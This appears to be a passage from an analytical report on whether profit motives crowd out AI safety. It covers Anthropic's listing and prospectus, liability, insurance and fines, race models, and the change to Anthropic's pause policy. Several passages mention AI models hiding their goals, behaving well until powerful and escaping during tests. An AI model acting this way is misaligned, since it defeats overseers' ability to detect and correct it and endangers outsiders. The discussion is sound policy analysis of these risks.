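Investors also hold the company to an unusually high standard for growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower early figure, called this "not good growth" and noted that prediction markets had marked the company down by about 4 percent on the news.

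A falling share price affects Anthropic mainly by reducing the value of employees' shares and the amount the company could raise by selling more. It takes no cash from the company, and new shareholders have little other influence, because the co-founders hold a narrow majority of votes on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board. But a 1 percent fall from a value of $1.3 trillion is a loss of $13 billion, more than twenty times the revenue lost in the example of the one-month delay. If investors take a delay as a sign that the company is falling behind, their reaction could therefore matter far more to staff than the lost sales. The price might not fall at all, though, if investors see the delay as evidence of good management.

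Roberto Tallarita has warned that Anthropic's share price will react to costly safety decisions. This is still a forecast, because Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks and has not yet had to report quarterly results to its new shareholders.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, but has since delayed its plans. In an interview reported in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had a lot to do, including what would be "required for safety and alignment", and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, gives 2027 as the new date. In late November NPR still described the plans as delayed.

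If Altman's explanation is right, OpenAI has delayed raising money from the public because of safety, which is evidence against the idea that frontier developers must always put capital first. But the delay has done OpenAI little harm that outsiders can measure, because the company can still raise money privately. Waiting also lets OpenAI see how investors treat Anthropic. PitchBook expected Anthropic's profit margin to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares, so Anthropic's results may put pressure on OpenAI before it has any public shareholders.

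### What the prospectus tells investors about catastrophe and purpose

Anthropic warns investors about risks in about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its S-1 filing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company acknowledges concerns, including some "within our organization", that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that AI systems could act harmfully on their own and at scale. It also says that its models already do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. It adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".

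ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. The company also states that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

Warnings like these protect a company against later lawsuits by investors, so they are poor evidence of how much it will spend to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. If so, the audience for the prospectus has already affected what the company says, though not necessarily what it does.

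Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, observes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus treats each harm as a possible cost to the company. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harms to everyone else. Anthropic can hardly be blamed for writing a prospectus for investors, since that is its purpose, but the criticism identifies the harms that investors have least reason to ask about.

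The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must "balance" its stockholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose, which does not require it to put purpose first. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) say that the arrangements leave the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The balancing requirement does allow the directors to spend shareholders' money on safety, and investors knew this when they bought their shares.

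### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people in the AI safety community think that such permission is worthless, because a company that used it freely would not remain a frontier developer for long. They start from the founders' own case for building AI, which is that a cautious company can influence the technology only if it stays at the frontier, where it has the newest models to study and can attract the best researchers. Staying there takes more compute than anyone except the largest technology companies and investors can provide. These funders want profits, and they will not invest billions in a model if they believe the company may withhold it for altruistic reasons when the risk of lawsuits would not justify doing so. They could instead fund a less scrupulous rival or build a model themselves. Proponents of this argument conclude that any company that stays at the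 frontier must act as if it wanted only profit, whatever its founders believe, because one that refuses will lose its compute and be replaced.

In November 2023, Microsoft influenced who ran OpenAI without having a seat on its board. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of compute, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wished to follow. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

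The argument explains well why no frontier developer can ignore its funders, but it does not show that each must earn as much as it possibly can. Funders need to expect a return that is good enough compared with what they could get elsewhere, and a company likely to exceed that return can give up some profit. Funders also cannot observe most of the decisions that matter, such as whether a research team gets another 2 percent of the chips. The episode at OpenAI began when the board removed a chief executive whom investors and most of the staff supported, a much more drastic act than delaying a model. Anthropic, with more than $100 billion in cash, could pay for many delays before it needed anyone's approval.

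Investors in AI may also be willing to wait. Those who bought Anthropic's shares were paying mostly for revenue that might arrive in 2030 or later, so a delay of a month or so need not alarm them. But the longer they wait, the more money they expect back. An investor who requires a return of 20 percent a year and waits ten years expects to get back more than six times the original sum. Such an investor can tolerate long research projects that eventually make a great deal of money, but this doesn't help safety work that will never make that much.

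The founders' votes protect them against impatient shareholders, but not against a supplier who wants to be paid. Whether the founders use those votes to protect safety also depends on their intentions, and at Anthropic they each own shares worth more than $20 billion.

The remaining reply is that a disaster would destroy the investment too, so investors should want to prevent one. How much they should pay depends on how they value the future. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an investor requires a return of 20 percent a year and faces a loss of $100 billion in ten years' time. Its value today is

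$100 billion ÷ 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $16 billion

If the one-month delay costs $0.56 billion, it is worth it to this investor only if it lowers the probability of the loss by at least 3.5 percentage points. For someone who discounts the future at 2 percent a year, the same loss is worth about $82 billion today, so a reduction of 0.7 points is enough. A delay that lowers the risk by 2 points is therefore worth the cost to the second person but not to the first, even though both want to avoid the disaster.

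Investors also leave most of the harm from a catastrophe out of their calculations, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, even if the damage to everyone else is many times greater. Insurance does not make up the difference, since Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. A large asset manager would have good financial reasons to pay for safety at Anthropic, because it also owns parts of thousands of other companies that a catastrophe would ruin, but it has very few votes in the company.

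## Which safety work pays for itself

The second premise of the argument is that much long-term safety work earns nothing within the period that investors care about. Whether a precaution pays for a company depends largely on who would suffer without it. If customers would suffer, they will pay more for a safer product. People who aren't customers pay the company nothing, so it gains little from protecting them unless the law makes it cover their losses. Some disasters would cost more than the whole company is worth, and then even the law cannot make it pay in full.

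In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sorts accidents by victim and size and gives examples of each kind.

| | Small, frequent accidents | Rare accidents costing over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Customers suffer | Someone acts on a model's faulty advice | An AI coding agent adds a bug to a customer's core software, causing widespread shutdowns |
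| Outsiders suffer | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

A developer has a strong commercial reason to keep its model from giving bad advice, because people who keep getting it will cancel their subscriptions. It has a much weaker commercial reason to stop a model from escaping during a test, because the victims would be strangers, no customer is using the model yet, and the accident may never happen.

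Losses to strangers are an externality. Suppose a filter that stops a model from making fake nude pictures of real people costs $10 million a year. Each year it prevents $50 million in harm to the people in the pictures and saves the company $2 million in lost business. The filter is clearly worth having, but the company loses $8 million a year by installing it.

Benefits can also go to people outside a transaction. If a developer spends $10 million on a test for hidden goals and publishes it, the test may be worth $5 million to the developer and $40 million to its rivals. The developer again has a financial reason not to do the work, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

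### How much safety customers pay for

Commercial incentives produce a good deal of safety when accidents hurt the companies that use AI. Tsoy shows this with a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, directly suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty.

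The provider and the agencies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much to spend on further safety training for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each of them maximises profit and anticipates what will happen in the later steps.

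Tsoy measures safety by the amount of data used in safety training. If the provider's level is *n* and an agency adds *k* of its own, the agency's total is *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the provider's general safety training carries over to the agency's particular work. Each agency brings its total up to

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

unless the provider has already exceeded that level. The symbols mean the following:

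- *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents, per unit sold, before any extra safety training.
- β is how quickly that cost falls as safety data increases.
- *A* is how sensitive the agency's profit is to its cost per unit.
- λ is the price of one unit of safety data.

If β = 1 and βbA/λ = 100, then k_m is the square root of 100, or 10. At a price of 1 per unit of data, an agency that supplied all 10 units itself would spend 10 on safety and lose 10 to accidents, for a total of 20. The total would rise to 25 if it supplied only 5 units, because accidents would cost 20, or if it supplied 20 units, because it would spend 20 on safety. If the cost of accidents *b* doubles, k_m rises only to about 14, because each additional unit of data prevents less harm than the one before.

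Competition among the agencies raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so much of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose there are ten agencies whose services are moderately similar, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. If competing agencies choose a safety level of 10, Tsoy's formulas imply that a level of 5 would maximise industry profit and a level of about 9.7 would maximise market welfare, which also includes what consumers gain from the services. Competition therefore brings safety close to the level that maximises welfare, although this measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors does not keep raising safety, because each agency earns less and has less to gain from reducing its costs.

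The provider has a different problem, because its safety training benefits all ten agencies but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, that safety data costs the provider and the agencies the same, that the agencies pay by subscription, and that the provider has half of the bargaining power. The provider then chooses a level of

(10 × ½ × ½)² = 6.25

whereas the best level for the industry is

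(10 × ½)² = 25

At 6.25 units, one more unit would cost the provider 1 and save the agencies a total of 2. The provider stops there because it would receive half of that saving through higher fees, which would only just cover its cost.

The agencies make up the difference at their own expense. A provider's level of 6.25 contributes 2.5 to each agency's total, so each agency adds 7.5 to reach 10. At the level that is best for the industry, the provider would contribute 5 and each agency would add 5. The services are equally safe in both cases, but in this example the provider's underinvestment raises the industry's safety spending from 74 to about 80.

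Competition between providers would reduce the fees, but in Tsoy's extension of the model it does not change how much they invest in safety. This is relevant to Anthropic, which lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Falling prices need not mean less product safety work, as long as customers still pay more for a safer model.

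Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. It also assumes that travel agencies notice accidents, pay for them and can prevent them. None of this is true of an AI model that hides its goals. A travel agency can't detect hidden goals and has little reason to look for them, so if the AI provider does too little to find them, its customers will not do the rest.

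### Harm to outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, lists market failures as one of four kinds of obstacles to managing those risks. It finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". Its example is intimate imagery made without consent, which harms victims in ways that the product's price does not reflect.

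xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. xAI restricted the feature amid a public outcry and an investigation by California's attorney general. Many of the victims had never been customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere, but they could see what had happened and knew which company to blame. Someone harmed years from now by a more capable model may not be able to trace the harm to a decision a developer made in 2026.

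The report also finds that delaying a release to do more testing can put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and that it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long run. The report supports the premise that companies have too little incentive to protect outsiders, but does not estimate how much less safety work they do as a result.

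### Losses larger than the company

A company that can go bankrupt has a further reason to underinvest in preventing disasters. People and firms that cannot fully pay the damages a court awards against them take too little care, because any loss beyond their assets falls on someone else (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and there is a 1 percent chance that its model will cause $5 trillion of damage. A precaution that halves this chance is worth $25 billion to society, which is half a percent of $5 trillion. It is worth only $5 billion to the owners, who cannot lose more than the company. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the owners have a financial reason to skip it.

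The incentive is even weaker for precautions that limit the damage. Suppose the developer could build an emergency system that would cut the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. This too would be worth $25 billion to society but nothing to the owners, because the accident would ruin them either way.

Trout also describes a small effect in the other direction, drawing on the economist Randolph Beard. If the company goes bankrupt, its victims get whatever money it has left, so the owners do not bear the full cost of earlier spending on precautions. A 1 percent chance of bankruptcy reduces the owners' cost by only about 1 percent, so the effect makes little difference for rare disasters.

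Human extinction is the extreme case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous respondent who says that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI capable of automating the whole economy. If the same AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The respondent describes the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms", and adds that every developer's employees are also at risk from other developers' recklessness. The people who make these decisions would die too, so they have a strong personal reason for caution even though the company has no corresponding financial one.

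Trout doubts that bankruptcy is the main problem for frontier developers. Trout asks whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt a developer, because that is about the most commercial insurers can cover for one company. When Trout wrote in 2025, a liability of that size clearly would not have bankrupted Alphabet or Microsoft but might well have bankrupted Anthropic. Anthropic has since grown much richer. Nolan reports that at the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than seven times the $20 billion liability.

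This makes the judgment-proof problem less important for a $20 billion accident, but a company with $146.6 billion still cannot pay for a $5 trillion one. Trout also argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve for accidents. If that is right, making developers able to pay would not be enough to make them careful. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share and to safety research that mostly benefits rivals.

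### The case that profit will fund safety

Some people in the AI safety community expect commercial incentives to pay for much more safety work than critics think. They mainly argue that businesses will not give important tasks to AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, unless they trust the agents. Trout notes that unreliable models have slowed AI adoption in core financial work, and that a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would have a large advantage.

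Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the industry's most useful commercial techniques, came out of safety research. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Developers have refined the method extensively, and it is still central to their products.

Cybersecurity is a precedent for a whole industry that profits from preventing harm. As breaches became more expensive, companies began to spend heavily on preventing them, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling protection. Supporters of AI safety start-ups expect a similar market for tools that test models, monitor agents and block misuse. They add that investors have far more money than the few philanthropists who fund safety research, and that selling to paying customers quickly shows whether a tool is useful.

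This argument is strongest for safety problems that customers can already see. A bank that lets an agent move money has good reason to buy a monitor that detects when the agent disobeys instructions. The same monitor might one day detect a much more capable model pursuing goals of its own. As businesses give agents more access to their systems, some safety work that used to be purely long-term may become profitable.

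Customers can't reward developers for safety properties they can't observe. A model that hides its goals and works diligently until it is more powerful is, until then, as good a product as an honest one. Research that could distinguish the two may even cost the developer money by showing that a profitable model is unsafe to release. Interpretability research has more commercial uses, since understanding how a model works can help developers fix ordinary faults, but a developer could still stop well short of the understanding needed to detect deception.

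Trout draws a similar distinction between improving established methods and exploratory research. Companies usually invest too little in exploratory research because it has large upfront costs and uncertain results, and rivals can often use its discoveries. Trout's evidence that this happens in AI includes a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which about 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests to Trout that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. However, the survey measures researchers' opinions, not companies' budgets, and changing a question's wording can affect the answers for other reasons.

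The comparison with cybersecurity has a similar limit. Companies learned to pay for security because breaches were common, and the companies that suffered them usually survived to buy better protection. Companies cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once.

Some critics also worry that if a new safety technique makes agents reliable enough to sell more widely, developers may use it to move faster, leaving the overall risk as high as before. The technique would still be real safety work, but its success would not show that profit was making AI safer.

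The second premise therefore applies to less work than critics sometimes suggest. Developers have good commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and some of that work will also help with later risks. But the exceptions include exploratory research on deceptive models and precautions against rare disasters, the kinds of work that people worried about the long term most want.

### Liability and insurance

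Liability law could give developers a reason to do this work by making them pay for the harm they cause, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why this may be difficult. An accident can involve the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. Victims may be unable to show who was at fault, especially since developers keep much of the relevant information private. Fault is even harder to establish when AI agents work with less human oversight.

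Which company pays for accidents may matter less than whether any company does. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that dividing an existing liability between the provider and its customers has no effect on safety, because the provider charges higher fees to cover its share. Adding a new liability encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is larger if safety training can prevent most of the accidents.

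Insurance can turn a possible future loss into an annual bill. If a $20 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer has to charge at least $200 million a year to break even. A developer that can prove it has halved the risk should save about $100 million a year, so even a manager who thinks only about this year's budget has a reason to reduce the risk.

A company that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, so governments would have to require it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they cannot, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that firms took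 less care when they could not pay for accidents, and that compulsory insurance improved the results. But insurers know much less about whether an AI model is concealing its goals than they do about oil wells.

Existing insurance policies offer little protection against catastrophes. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even a full $20 billion of cover would pay for only 0.4 percent of a $5 trillion loss. Trout argues that insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against insurable accidents may also reduce the risk of much larger ones. This is plausible for precautions such as keeping models from escaping during tests, but less plausible for dangers that appear only in more capable models.

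Trout recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer the developers own jointly. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. A joint insurer could also pay for research that no single developer would fund, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control untrustworthy agents. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on existing products.

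This proposal is modelled on the American nuclear industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, which now uses the inspection results to set premiums. The example is encouraging, but the accident happened even though the station's operators already had liability insurance, and the owners created the new institutions only afterwards. A government regulator can also take away a plant's licence, so insurance alone cannot explain the improvement in safety.

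### Fines

Regulators can avoid the judgment-proof problem by fining companies for failing to take precautions, since a company can still pay before a disaster. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety never reduces total safety, although a strict one may make the business unprofitable. The minimum has an effect only if it is higher than what companies would choose anyway. In the example in which each agency chooses a level of 10, a minimum of 8 would change nothing, while a minimum of 12 would raise safety by a fifth.

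The size of a fine matters if the precaution is expensive. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The fine may still be enough to make a company file a report, since a report is cheap and breaking the law is embarrassing, but it could not by itself persuade a company to postpone a major release.

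The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using the previous year's turnover makes the limit much lower relative to current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, which would make the maximum fine in 2026 about $135 million, less than a day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If fourth-quarter revenue in 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the maximum in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

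A fine of that size could affect a release decision. In the earlier illustration, delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic $0.56 billion. If skipping the delay risked a $1.5 billion fine, delaying would be cheaper if the chance of the fine were above about 37 percent. For the risk to be that high, regulators would have to detect violations fairly reliably and impose something close to the maximum fine. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

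Regulators can fine a company for skipping a known precaution, but not for failing to use a method that nobody has invented, so fines are better at making developers run established tests than at making them pay for research into new ones. Tsoy considers subsidies for safety spending, and Trout regards public research grants as essential for exploratory work. Subsidies and grants would both support work that developers have little commercial reason to fund, but taxpayers would then bear a cost that the developers' business helped create.

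## Whether competition forces companies to lower their standards

The third premise of the argument is that competition among developers hurts those that pay for precautions their rivals skip, and hurts them enough to change what careful companies do. Competition among the businesses that use the developers' models can have the opposite effect, as it did with the travel agencies in Tsoy's model.

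### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

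A team's payoff depends on who wins and whether the AI works:

- It gets 1 if it wins and its AI works.
- It gets 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works.
- It gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Armstrong and colleagues use a number *e*, which they call enmity, to measure how bad it is for a team to lose. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Owners who care only about their shares have an enmity close to 1 if the winner takes the whole market, because a rival's success and a disaster both leave them with nothing. People who mainly want AI to turn out well have a low enmity, unless they distrust what the rival would do with it.

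Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The follower compares two payoffs:

overtaking: *s* − Δ

letting the leader win: *s* × (1 − *e*)

It holds back as long as overtaking pays no more than losing, which is true if

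*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

So Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower would get a payoff of 0.2 whether or not it overtook the leader, so it has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The leader has to cut its precautions because the follower now has more to gain from winning, not because the leader has become more reckless. If investors' expectations raised the enmity, the 0.2 drop in safety is a case of commercial incentives crowding out safety.

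Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines how capable each team is. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
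| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the gap between the best two is usually smaller. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Adding teams can then reduce the risk if capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners.

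The more surprising result is that information about capabilities increases the risk. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team without this information gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each cut. Frontier developers publish their models' test scores, so they are closer to the informed case, which is more dangerous. The result covers only knowledge of capabilities, and knowledge of rivals' precautions could well reduce the risk, since a company can only match a precaution it knows about.

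Two of the model's assumptions fit today's market poorly. The first is that there is a single winner. Several developers now sell models, and the company in second place can still earn billions, which keeps enmity below 1. The assumption would fit better if the first developer to create AI that builds better AI gained a permanent lead. The second is that each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers release several models a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Armstrong and colleagues mention modeling the race over time as a possible refinement, but they solve directly for the equilibrium.

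The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which was not true of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts. But it does explain why a company with a narrow lead risks losing it by being cautious, and why that risk matters more when the company has more to lose.

### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a multi-round race with people recruited online. They paired the participants and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the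 fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

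The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. They were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. A separate measure of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. At a maximum of 90 percent, the best of the four simple strategies the researchers analysed was to start with Safe and then copy the rival, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

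The rival's last move was the best predictor of what participants did. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. A race to the bottom would spread this way, but careful behaviour can too.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. Players who were ahead were clearly less likely to choose Unsafe only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Even this difference was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

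The experiment also cannot show how much competition matters, because it had no comparison group developing the same technology without a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. AI developers can pass much of the harm on to outsiders, so they may have even less reason to be careful than the participants.

### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines have competed for decades in a business where cutting corners can kill people, and they have to report their accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether an airline's operating margin (profit before tax and interest as a share of revenue) predicted its accident rate the following year, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose adjusted for the length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every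 airline.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself in better and worse years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers achieve both high profits and safe flights.

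The connection seems strongest for smaller airlines, with no clear effect for large ones. Reports of dangerous incidents short of accidents follow a similar pattern. Among small airlines in the 1980s, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily or because the federal safety regulator watches them more closely.

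These results concern low profits, and competition is only one possible cause of those. A more direct test came in 1978, when the United States let airlines compete on fares and routes but still required them all to meet the same federal safety standards. Rose's data show no increase in accident risk afterwards. AI developers, however, have no regulator with comparable powers over their research.

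A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Madsen at Brigham Young University, found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Airlines were safest when their profits were well above or well below their targets. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. Madsen did not think managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. If AI companies behave similarly, a listed company close to its quarterly target may be more worrying than one far below it.

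### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first published attempt by a frontier developer to decide in advance when it would pause. It made conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

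The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

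On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But the stronger security needed to stop governments from stealing its most dangerous models became a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. In return it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

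An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would change what Anthropic does:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
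| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay cover few realistic situations. A company with a clear lead can be careful anyway, as the race model shows. The promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and three of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index received an F overall. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race between careful and careless developers, where competition puts the most pressure on safety.

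### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

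Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. Governments had done less than it expected. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which judged the highest standard of security for models "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

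Williams and Freund add that the original policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to pay for expensive safeguards or to stop. Removing these obligations may produce more honest reports.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expected people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to think otherwise. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and had not corrected them.

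Williams and Freund at first criticized Anthropic for dropping its explicit promise to pause, but became more positive. They still see a loss, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny that reporting high risk will not, and a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep.

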